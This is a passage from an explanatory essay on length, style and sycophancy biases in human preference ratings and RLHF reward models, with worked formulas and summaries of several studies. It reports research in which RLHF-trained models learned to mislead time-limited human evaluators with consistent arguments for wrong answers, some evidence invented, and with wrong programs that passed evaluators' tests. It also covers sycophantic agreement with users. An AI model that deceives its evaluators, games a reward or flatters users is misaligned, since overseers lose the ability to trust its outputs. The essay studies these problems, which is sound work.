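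| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On difficult prompts, GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. These changes measure how much a model's wins correlated with longer, more heavily formatted answers. They don't show that the people who voted for Grok-2-mini were wrong, since its longer answers may have contained more of what they wanted.

LMSYS makes a similar point about its own analysis. Working through a reasoning problem step by step can make an answer both longer and more often correct, and the formula has no separate term for correctness. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because lists tend to appear in longer answers and their weight then included some of the effect of length. The formula never includes useful content, so the weight for length can include some of the effect of content in the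 same way.

Some of the apparent preference for length could be a preference for getting an answer at all, since refusals tend to be short. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, attributes the gap between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet partly to GPT-4o-mini's distinctive lists and line breaks and partly to Claude refusing too many requests.

The tomato answers show what the adjustment does. Suppose 80% of voters prefer the useful 400-word answer to the short one, and 60% prefer the repetitive 400-word answer to the short one. Both pairs have the same gap in length. If length is the only thing in the formula and both pairs get equal numbers of votes, the best estimate of its effect is the one that predicts a 70% win for either long answer. Removing that effect lowers the useful answer's win rate from 80% to 63% and the repetitive answer's from 60% to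 39%. (The subtraction is on the scale of Bradley-Terry scores: ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.54, which corresponds to 63%.)

The adjustment correctly ranks the repetitive answer below the short one. But it deducts just as much from the useful answer's score, even though that answer needed the extra words for its two extra facts. The Arena calculation also makes the same deduction for a given gap in length, regardless of content, although it estimates each model's strength as well.

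Length-controlled evaluation with AI judges has the same limitation. AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 as a judge, has a version that adjusts win rates for length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison in which a standard reward model picked the best of eight answers to each prompt. The win rate of its picks against the baseline was 73.8% before the adjustment and 68.3% after it. The 5.5-point difference could be bias, useful detail or both.

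### What newer votes show

People who ask their own questions also prefer longer answers. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, runs a chat application that occasionally shows users two answers mid-conversation and asks which they prefer, with ties allowed. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These users had a reason to care about the answer, so hurried paid rating can't fully explain the preference.

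Better models may also write more, and the raw percentages don't account for this. When Scale AI controlled for length, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1st to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th, while Claude Opus 4 rose from 6th to 3rd. Gemini's popularity was therefore partly tied to its longer answers. As with the Arena rankings, the votes don't show whether users found the extra text useful.

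Scale AI also found that users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. The company suggests that users subconsciously treat a long wait as evidence of a more thorough answer, which would make waiting time another shortcut for judging quality rather than something they value in itself. Slow answers may also be better in some cases. Versions of Claude that spend extra time reasoning before they reply beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts, though they had little advantage on easier ones. Randomly delaying answers would separate the effect of the wait from the effect of the reasoning.

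Votes also correlate with aspects of style other than length and formatting. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emoji and emotional tone to the formula, after which Grok-3 dropped and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Arena again cautions that positive tone and good answers may go together for other reasons.

But people sometimes choose the less polished answer, and reward models can fail to predict those choices. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used Arena votes to build a test in which style conflicts with people's choices. Five reward models agreed with the voters only 20% to 51% of the time. Because the test focuses on these conflicts, even a reward model that perfectly matched the average voter's taste for style could do badly on it. The low scores show that these models often miss exceptions to the preference for polish, but they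 don't establish that the models exaggerate it.

### Whether preferences should be independent of length

Many attempts to correct length bias aim for a reward that doesn't vary with length. Zhao and colleagues trained their reward model to minimize its correlation with the length effect they had estimated, but they admit that the ideal correlation may not be zero. They write that whether human preferences are entirely independent of length "remains a question worthy of further investigation". People often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones, and some users ask for detail.

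These results don't show whether raters prefer longer answers for their detail or for length itself. In the test portion of Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, raters had chosen the longer answer 58% of the time. A reward model trained on the same dataset gave steadily higher scores as answers grew to about 100 tokens, then scores leveled off or fell slightly. This pattern is consistent with useful detail running out at around that length, but also with raters using length to rule out very short answers and paying little attention to it after that.

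Whether length is a spurious feature also depends on what else the researcher measures. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call a feature spurious if an answer's expected true value doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other measured features are held fixed. If a researcher counts the useful facts in each tomato answer, knowing its length doesn't help predict its value any further, so length is spurious. Length isn't spurious if the researcher measures only tone and formatting, because it is then a clue to how many facts an answer contains. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that length is partly informative about quality, and also found that penalizing it can have side effects.

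If longer answers really are better on average, a reward model whose scores don't correlate with length must undervalue some useful long answers. A developer may still want such a model, for example to keep answers short on a phone screen, but it would then be adding its own preference rather than correcting the raters' mistakes.

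## How the reward model learns an error and training enlarges it

If raters modestly prefer one kind of answer, the chatbot can end up giving that kind almost every time, because training favors whichever answer scores higher and nothing in the method keeps the chatbot's answers in the same proportions as the raters' preferences.

### From 60% of choices to 94% of answers

Suppose a chatbot, asked when a treaty was signed, either states the wrong year confidently or gives the right year with a hedge. Before RLHF, it gives the confident wrong answer 20% of the time. Raters who compare the two answers choose the wrong one 60% of the time.

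A 60% preference corresponds, as before, to a Bradley-Terry gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, here in favor of the wrong answer.

Training then balances the score against the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The standard penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from where they began. A small β makes drifting cheap. If training finds the best possible balance, the probability of answer y to prompt x becomes

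$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where π₀ is the starting probability, r is the score, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Lamparth and colleagues build their analysis of reward bias on this formula, as do Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

With only two answers, the rescaling cancels out of the odds, meaning the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other:

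$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \exp(\text{gap}/\beta)$$

If β is 0.1, the multiplier is exp(4.05), or about 58. The odds of the wrong answer rise from 0.25 (0.2/0.8) to about 14.4, so the probability that the chatbot gives it rises from 20% to about 94%.

The multiplier is also 1.5 to the tenth power, so training has in effect taken the raters' odds of 3 to 2 and multiplied them together ten times. Other values of β and other levels of rater preference give these results, always starting from a chatbot that gives the wrong answer 20% of the time:

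| Raters who choose the wrong answer | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 52% | 21% | 27% | 36% |
| 55% | 23% | 41% | 65% |
| 60% | 27% | 65% | 94% |

The top row shows why developers use the method. Even if raters choose the right answer only 60% of the time, training can still almost eliminate the wrong one. The same arithmetic amplifies bad judgment as well as good, so the outcome depends heavily on whether raters choose the right answer more or less than half the time. A 52% preference for the wrong answer is so slight that a developer would need thousands of comparisons to be confident it exists, yet at β = 0.1 it raises the error rate from 20% to 36%.

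A developer can also use the reward model without training the chatbot further, by sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. In the treaty example, the wrong answer is chosen whenever it appears in the sample. With eight samples, that happens 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). The size of the gap in scores no longer matters, so the wrong answer would be chosen just as often if raters preferred it 51% of the time as if they preferred it 60% of the time.

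### What the example idealizes

The effect of β = 0.1 depends on the scale of the scores. Lamparth and colleagues point out that doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore produce different chatbots if one spreads its scores more widely. The example uses raw Bradley-Terry scores. A developer who rescaled them before training would get a different result from the same raters and β.

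The example also assumes that the reward model reproduces the 60% exactly, that training reaches the optimum, and that raters' preferences on this question are stable. In practice, developers have a limited number of comparisons, fit one reward model to all their prompts, and stop training when they like the results or run out of budget. They also can't adjust the chatbot on one prompt without changing its answers to others.

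The most consequential simplification is that there are only two answers. A chatbot can word a wrong answer in thousands of ways, and some of them will score much higher than others. Shapira and colleagues work out what happens in this case. Let p be the rate at which the starting chatbot gives answers of the bad kind. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the bad answers, m₀ the average over the others, and Z the average over all of them. Then

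$$\text{change in the rate of bad answers} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

In the treaty example, this is 0.16 × 56.7/12.3, or about 0.74, which is the rise from 20% to 94%.

Because the formula averages exponentials, a few answers with very high scores can outweigh all the rest. Suppose a user states a misconception and the chatbot agrees 20% of the time. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers are clumsy and score 1 point below a correction, but one in ten is polished and scores 1 point above it. Corrections therefore score 0.8 points higher on average. Gentle training with β = 1 lowers the rate of agreement from 20% to 13%. Stronger training with β = 0.1 raises it to more than 99%, and nearly all the agreeing answers are then polished. A developer who checked average scores or tested the chatbot early in training would conclude that the reward model discouraged sycophancy.

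Shapira and colleagues show that outliers can also work in the other direction. Raters may choose the agreeing answer in most pairs and still produce a reward model that favors corrections on average, if a few corrections win overwhelmingly. This is because the average score depends on the log-odds of each choice, and a 98% win counts for almost ten times as much as a 60% win.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), training has less effect when the chatbot almost never gives the bad answer. Shapira and colleagues say this effectively eliminates the problem where the starting model is confident in what it knows. But with a multiplier of 58, the model has to be very confident. A wrong answer that it gives 1% of the time would rise to 37%, and the result would stay below 1% only if the model initially gave the wrong answer something like one time in ten thousand.

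### Tests of the mechanism

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake. They took questions with known answers and added pressure from the user, such as a tentative suggestion of a wrong answer or a challenge to a previous reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score.

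The researchers then sampled answers from a chatbot that had not been through RLHF and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of samples grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward model had favored agreement and less sycophantic on the others. This result follows partly from the method, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. It wasn't guaranteed, though, because the researchers sorted the prompts by average scores on another model's answers, while the selection depended on the top scores. A version of the chatbot that had been through RLHF was also more sycophantic overall than the version that hadn't.

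The formula's predictions call for some caution, because one training run did not match them. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model for 600 steps against a public reward model from the Skywork family, with β at 0.02, and the chatbot's stated confidence and accuracy both stayed at their starting levels. The formula would have predicted more confident wording, because *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that the same reward model scores direct answers above hedged ones. The chatbot's confidence could have risen, since it did when the researchers added a penalty for length.

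Perhaps 600 training steps were too few. Or the bias may have little effect in ordinary prose, as Fein and colleagues measured it by putting a stock hedging phrase in front of answers to exam questions. Either way, finding a bias in a reward model doesn't establish that a chatbot trained on it will acquire the same bias.

### Where a reward model's bias comes from

So far the bias has come from the raters. In Shapira and colleagues' theory it can only come from them, because the theory assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them all. They conclude that sycophancy is a feature of people's preferences and not a failure of reward modeling. With limited data, a reward model can also pick up a bias from which answers raters happened to see, or from extrapolating to answers unlike any they judged.

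A real rater bias would show up when two answers differ only in the trait that raters favor. For example, raters biased toward confidence would pick the more confident-sounding answer more than half the time. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favor agreement with a user because it seems more supportive or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They offer this as a conjecture and don't test it.

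A reward model can also learn to favor unhedged answers by an accident of the data, even when the raters have no such preference. Suppose a developer collects comparisons between an old chatbot that hedges a lot and is often wrong and a new one that hedges little and is usually right. Raters who care only about accuracy will mostly choose the unhedged answers. The reward model can predict their choices fairly well by checking for hedges, which is easier than checking facts.

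In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) deliberately made an answer's style or length correlate with its correctness in the training data. They began with pairs of answers to math problems in which the preferred answer was correct and the other was wrong. In a chosen share of the pairs, they had GPT-4o rewrite the correct answer in a more conversational style and the wrong one in a more formal style. In another version, they lengthened the correct answer by adding a paraphrase of it. Nobody had preferred these answers for their style or length, but the reward models learned to use both. An ordinary reward model was more affected by these correlations than one that had to write out its reasons before choosing.

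A reward model has to extrapolate when it scores answers unlike those the raters compared. Suppose raters saw answers of up to 300 words and tended to like the longer ones. A reward model whose scores keep rising past 300 words fits their comparisons exactly as well as one whose scores level off there, so the comparisons don't determine what score a 900-word answer should get. Training makes this worse because it moves the chatbot toward high scores, and the highest scores may go to answers unlike any the raters saw. Lamparth and colleagues note that many reward functions explain the same comparisons equally well, and that collecting more of the same data doesn't remove the ambiguity.

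The language model on which the developer built the reward model may help determine how it fills in the gaps the raters leave. Fein and colleagues tested three Skywork reward models that were trained through the same pipeline but built on different language models. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the three favored that answer 24%, 31% and 43% of the time. The raters can't explain that difference, but capacity may explain part of it, since the worst of the three is also by far the smallest.

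Only a preference that raters really have could plausibly count as their contribution to the behavior the developer intended. The raters who compared the old and new chatbots wanted accuracy, so a reward model that penalizes every hedge misrepresents their preference. They expressed no view on the 900-word answer. A developer that defends a learned tendency by saying "people preferred it" therefore has to show that people did, and a high reward model score is not evidence of that.

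### Reward models and people judging the same altered answers

The direct way to check is to change one feature of an answer, then compare which version people prefer with which version reward models score higher. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for five features. GPT-4o rewrote answers to make them longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, more agreeable to the user, or vaguer. It then rewrote each altered answer to undo the change, so that both versions in a pair were rewrites and any side effects of rewriting would roughly cancel.

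For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The four reward models were public and had all been trained on the same set of comparisons.

| How the answer was altered | Reward models preferred the altered answer | People preferred the altered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| More jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vaguer | about 61% | much less often |
| More structured, for example as a list | 89.5% | about as often |
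| More agreeable to the user | slightly less often than people | about 50% |

The researchers told GPT-4o to lengthen the answer and change nothing else, so the extra words were padding. People mostly disliked the longer answers, but reward models chose them most of the time. This is good evidence that part of the models' preference for length has nothing to do with useful detail, and that these readers, at least, did not share it.

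By contrast, reward models and people both very strongly preferred structured answers, and they disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. A bias toward lists may therefore accurately reflect what readers like. A developer could still object to it, but not on the ground that the reward model had learned those preferences incorrectly.

Reward models can match people's overall rates and still disagree with them about individual answers. For sycophancy, people and reward models chose the agreeable answer about equally often but disagreed on 40.6% of pairs. Where people split evenly, a reward model whose choices were unrelated to theirs would disagree with them 50% of the time, so these reward models only weakly predicted when people preferred the agreeable answer. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs.

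Across all five features, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. On average, people slightly tended to choose answers with less of a feature, while the reward model clearly tended to choose answers with more. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences than of people's, which understates the result because it leaves out the opposite signs.

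Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models. When only one of the two answers was structured, it won 65.5% of the time, which again suggests that people do prefer structure. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. Yet people chose the jargon-heavy version just 20.9% of the time when jargon was the main difference. Answers with technical terms were probably often better for other reasons, and the reward models learned to reward the terms as well.

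Length and vagueness are harder to explain, because the training comparisons don't seem to have favored long or vague answers enough to account for what the reward models learned. In the training sample, both features correlated with the winning answer about as much as they did with people's choices on the altered pairs. The reward models may have extrapolated, since answers rewritten to be vague may be unlike most answers in the comparisons. Or the underlying language models may have favored long or vague answers before they were trained on comparisons. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

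The comparison between people and reward models has some weaknesses. The participants came from Prolific and weren't the raters whose choices had trained the reward models, so part of the gap between people and models may reflect differences between the two groups of people. Three of the researchers judged the vague answers themselves because the questions were about technical research, and they knew what was being tested. With 100 pairs per feature, each percentage could easily be off by 8 to 10 points, though the gaps for length and jargon are more than twice that size.

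AI judges had the same problem, and their bias toward sycophancy was stronger than that of human raters. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the more agreeable answer about 75–85% of the time. A developer who replaced human raters with one of these models to reduce this bias would have increased it.

### Biases in newer reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five public reward models, including one that led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. They included the oldest, a DeBERTa model from 2023, for comparison. Most of the tests used exam-style questions with known answers, so they could identify wrong scores without relying on anyone's opinion.

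Some reward models still penalize hedging heavily. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. When the hedge was on the correct answer, the models' accuracy in ranking it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. The treaty example is therefore a fair description of how some reward models behave today. No raters took part in this test, however, so it doesn't show whether the penalty reflects a human preference.

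A separate test attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer. A good reward model should score the "high" label highest when the answer is correct and the "low" label highest when it isn't. The correlation between the highest-scoring label and correctness was 0.35 for the best reward model and almost zero for the DeBERTa model, where 1 is perfect.

To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues used only questions that the reward model got right when the user gave no opinion. They then added a suggestion from the user and recorded how often the reward model favored responses that agreed with the suggestion.

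| Reward model | Sided with a user who was wrong | Sided with a user who was right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

The newer models are much better than the old one at distinguishing good suggestions from bad ones. But in about a quarter of cases, even the best of them abandoned the answer it had ranked first only because a user had proposed something else. The AllenAI model almost always backs users who are right, but it also backs most users who are wrong.

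Length bias has reversed in several newer reward models. For each of a set of grade-school math problems, the researchers compared a wrong answer with a correct one of about 170 words, then with a correct one padded to about 480 words. The DeBERTa model picked the correct answer much more often when it was padded. These newer models picked it less often when it was padded, and sometimes preferred a shorter wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for wordiness and seem to have overcorrected, so this bias comes from an attempt to correct raters' errors rather than from the raters themselves.

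Fein and colleagues also found two biases that earlier work had not described. When a question listed several options, all five reward models favored some positions in the list over others, by between 2% and 28%. Scores also depended slightly on which language model an answer sounded like. To measure this, the researchers compared the probability of each of 4,800 answers under one language model with its probability under nine others. The correlations with reward were weak, around 0.1 on average, but reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for individual language models.

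An accident of the data could easily produce that last bias. Public comparison datasets contain many answers from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and if one family's answers were better on average, its phrasing would predict which answers win. Raters may also like some of these styles, but hardly any choose an answer because it sounds like a particular model family.

Fein and colleagues measured only reward models. They did not use them to train chatbots and see which biases would carry over, and they tested few of the open-ended questions for which developers depend most on human judgment. Commercial laboratories' reward models, which outsiders can't test, may be better or worse.

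### Human approval before and after training

If raters share the reward model's weaknesses, a chatbot that has learned to exploit the reward model may also fool the raters. The best-known test of this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which had people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF, on tasks where the researchers knew the correct answer.

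In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by picking one of two options and arguing for it. The 35 evaluators had three minutes, far too little to read the whole passage. In the other task, the model wrote a program, which ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to check. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, so someone who approved a wrong answer had made a mistake and wasn't expressing a preference for well-argued wrong answers.

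The question-answering model, built on Llama 2, went through RLHF twice, with different reward models. One reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgments of arguments like those in the task. For programming, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated one by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because they had noticed that evaluators typically tried two or three simple test cases.

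| Setup | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, reward from judged arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three setups, but the answers became barely more correct, if at all. In the second row, evaluators ended up performing worse than chance. They hadn't become lazier. They used their full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer checking the programs written after training.

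Judging by the evaluators' comments, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent before training, sometimes starting in favor of one option and ending in favor of the other. After training, they were more consistent and included more convincing evidence, some of it invented. The model's incorrect programs also became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers trained the model on actual correctness instead, it became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

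These results deserve more caution now than when they appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed the study's code and reported major bugs, which they say made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence there for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

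Even if the critique is right, evaluators did approve more wrong answers from the later models. The critique casts doubt on whether properly conducted RLHF would have produced those answers. Chandna and colleagues reran only one experiment, so the question remains open for the others. The programming experiment was the furthest from ordinary practice, because the original researchers designed its reward to imitate a hasty evaluator instead of learning it from people's choices.

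Wen and colleagues also argue, independently of their numbers, that if training has selected for errors that people overlook, the developer's own staff are likely to overlook them too and mistake the rise in approval for progress. A developer can usually catch more visible training faults, such as padding in every reply, by reading a few of the model's answers.

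## Why ratings alone cannot separate an error from a preference

Even a reward model that reproduced raters' choices perfectly wouldn't reveal whether they pick longer answers because they value length or because length misleads them. Comparisons record only what raters chose, and both explanations can predict the same choices.

### Two explanations for the same choices

Suppose a developer has counted and checked the useful facts in each answer, and has put everything else that matters about the content into one score. Length then can't be a stand-in for content that nobody measured, as it might be in the Arena rankings. Raters still lean toward longer answers, and the developer splits this leaning into two parts:

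$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\Delta C + (v + b)\,\Delta L\big)$$

Here ΔC is how much better A's content is than B's, and ΔL is how much longer A is, in hundreds of words. The weight v is how much raters value an extra hundred words, and b is how much those words sway their judgment beyond that value.

The preference hypothesis is that raters value length and judge without bias, so v is 0.3 and b is 0. The bias hypothesis is that they don't value length but their judgment is biased toward it, so v is 0 and b is 0.3.

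| Pair of answers | Raters who choose A, on both hypotheses | Better answer if length is a preference | Better answer if length is a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same content, A 100 words longer | 57% | A | Neither |
| Same content, A 200 words longer | 65% | A | Neither |
| A's content 1 point worse, A 400 words longer | 55% | A | B |

The hypotheses agree on every percentage, but in the last row they disagree about which answer is better.

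Bayes' rule shows why more comparisons don't help. For any set of comparisons D,

$$\frac{P(\text{preference} \mid D)}{P(\text{bias} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{preference})}{P(\text{bias})} \times \frac{P(D \mid \text{preference})}{P(D \mid \text{bias})}$$

The likelihood ratio between bias and preference is always 1, because both hypotheses give every possible set of choices the same probability. A developer who starts out thinking that bias is twice as likely as preference will still think so after a million comparisons.

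More data gives a more exact value for the sum of v and b, but it can't separate the two. If the sum is 0.3, v = 0.1 and b = 0.2 fit the ratings as well as v = 0.3 and b = 0. So do v = −0.3 and b = 0.6, which would describe raters who want short answers but whose judgment is strongly biased toward long ones.

With β at 0.1, as in the treaty example, training on a gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 20. This gives raters more of what they value if the preference hypothesis is true, but only more text to read if the bias hypothesis is true.

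A developer who trains on ordinary reward model scores has in effect adopted the preference hypothesis. The Bradley-Terry formula has no term b for a steady leaning, so any such leaning goes into the score as if raters valued it. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that the usual approach treats departures from what raters really prefer as uniform random noise. Lamparth and colleagues note that comparisons may not distinguish a spurious feature from a relevant one. They write that finer distinctions require stronger assumptions, such as experiments that change one feature or labels known to be right.

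### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why we can't find out what people want by choosing the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well, as scientists often do.

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function, which states how much the person values each outcome, and a planner, which turns those values into behavior. The planner includes the person's skills and biases. An AI observes only the behavior and has to infer the reward function and the planner from it. They assume that the AI knows what the person would do in every situation, so a lack of data isn't the problem.

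Their first result is that any reward function can explain any behavior. The proof pairs the reward function with a planner that ignores it and always produces the behavior that the AI observed. An AI that guesses the wrong reward function could do a great deal of harm, because whatever it does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest possible.

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out a planner that ignores the person's goals, even though such a planner sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. By this measure, three absurd explanations are among the simplest. For raters, these would be that they want nothing and choose by fixed habit, that they want exactly what they choose and never make a mistake, and that they want the opposite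 of what they choose and get it wrong every time.

These explanations are short because each adds almost nothing to a description of the behavior. No complete explanation can be much shorter, since it must be enough to generate the behavior.

A believable account of a person has to include much more, such as how strong each bias is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects people's judgment. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Including such details makes the program longer. We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a believable account from one in which the person has the opposite goals and pursues them as badly as possible, because reversing both takes very little extra code.

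Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that the absurd explanations are among the simplest assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give any explanation a short name. They conjecture, but do not prove, that believable explanations are more complex, because human biases are intricate and researchers have long failed to find a simple theory of human rationality.

In the length example, if either hypothesis is simpler, it is the preference hypothesis, because it needs no bias term. But the same would be true for any leaning that raters showed, so a developer who relied on simplicity to choose between the hypotheses could never discover a bias.

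Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we have to add "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior, because observation alone can't supply them. They compare this to David Hume's argument that what ought to be doesn't follow from what is. They also note that people constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. One such assumption might be that nobody who asks for the date of a treaty wants the wrong date.

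Seeing how a person reaches a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and stays in against Bob. She may want his money and think her cards are probably better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he can beat her. A readable program of her thinking would show which explanation was right, as long as its labels meant what they seemed to mean, but developers have nothing like this for raters.

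### Learning people's biases from data

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of experiences. He thinks finding a reasonable account of what the person wants would still be a wide-open problem. Interviews wouldn't help, because the table would already include everything the person would say if asked about their choices.

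Christiano calls the model of people's errors "the main affair". An AI that only predicts people accurately can imitate them but can't do better. Improving on them requires identifying which parts of their behavior to discard, and accurate prediction isn't enough for that. Christiano thinks the problem is manageable in narrow domains where people act almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not in designing a city.

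In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether an AI could learn biases and goals together, given some extra assumptions. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An AI that allows only for random error can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later.

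In their experiments, simulated people moved around grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some looked only a few steps ahead, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. The AI inferred the value of the squares from how these people moved, then planned its own route using those values. Averaged over all the simulated people, it earned these shares of the highest possible reward:

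| What the AI assumed about people | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| They act perfectly | 67% |
| They make only random errors | 80% |
| They have an unknown bias, and their goals are known on some grids | 90% |
| They have an unknown bias but are close to rational | 86% |
| They have an unknown bias, with neither of the other assumptions | 3% |

Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only with an added assumption about people's goals or rationality. Without such an assumption, the AI earned almost nothing, as expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's result. The learned planners were also imprecise, earning about 87% when the simulated person was perfectly rational, compared with 98% for an exact planner.

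These were artificial people in a toy world, so the percentages don't apply to raters. But a developer could include questions with known answers, which would serve a similar purpose to the grids where people's goals were known. If raters often chose long wrong answers over short correct ones, the developer could estimate b from those questions and subtract it everywhere else. This would work only if length swayed raters equally on questions of fact and questions of style. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues make a corresponding assumption that people plan the same way on similar tasks. They call it strong because people likely have different biases for different tasks.

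A bias that researchers understand can even help them infer what a person values. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their choice doesn't reveal which one they value more. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the larger reward, which shows the researchers which one they prefer.

### Kripke on regular mistakes in addition

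Philosophers have debated a similar problem about meaning. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that a person means addition by "plus", and not some other function that gives the same results for every sum they have done so far. One proposal is that it depends on how the person is disposed to answer any sum. Kripke objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes.

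Some people regularly forget to carry when they add, so they answer 35 instead of 45 when asked for 28 + 17. Their answers exactly fit a different rule, adding each column separately and carrying nothing. We would normally say that they mean addition and get it wrong, not that they follow this other rule flawlessly. But a complete list of the answers they would give fits both descriptions, and if meaning were just a matter of those answers, they could never be wrong. Kripke's point is that people's dispositions determine what answer they will give but not what answer they should give, which depends on what they mean.

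Raters who favor longer answers raise the same question, because they could be correctly following a rule that rewards length (the preference hypothesis) or misapplying a rule that doesn't (the bias hypothesis). We know the rule for addition, but we have no agreed rule for how long an answer about tomatoes should be.

Kripke's solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, was that we judge whether someone means addition by whether their answers agree with their community's. This works for one person who forgets to carry, but if the raters are the community, it doesn't help with a bias that most of them share.

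Simon Blackburn replied in *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984) that people's dispositions include more than their first answers. Someone who adds 28 and 17 and gets 35 because they forgot to carry may also be disposed to check the sum by counting objects and then withdraw the answer, while someone following a no-carry rule would see no reason to withdraw it. By the same reasoning, a rater who would take back a choice after learning the right year made a mistake, while one who would stand by a long answer after noticing its padding prefers that answer.

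This is a good reply when people would correct themselves, but it doesn't settle which corrections count. Kripke had considered defining the right answer as the one people would give after correction by others. If the others must always supply the right answer, the definition is circular. If they can supply any answer, they may talk suggestible people out of correct ones. A rater who changes their mind after reading a persuasive critique by an AI may likewise have been talked out of a correct answer.

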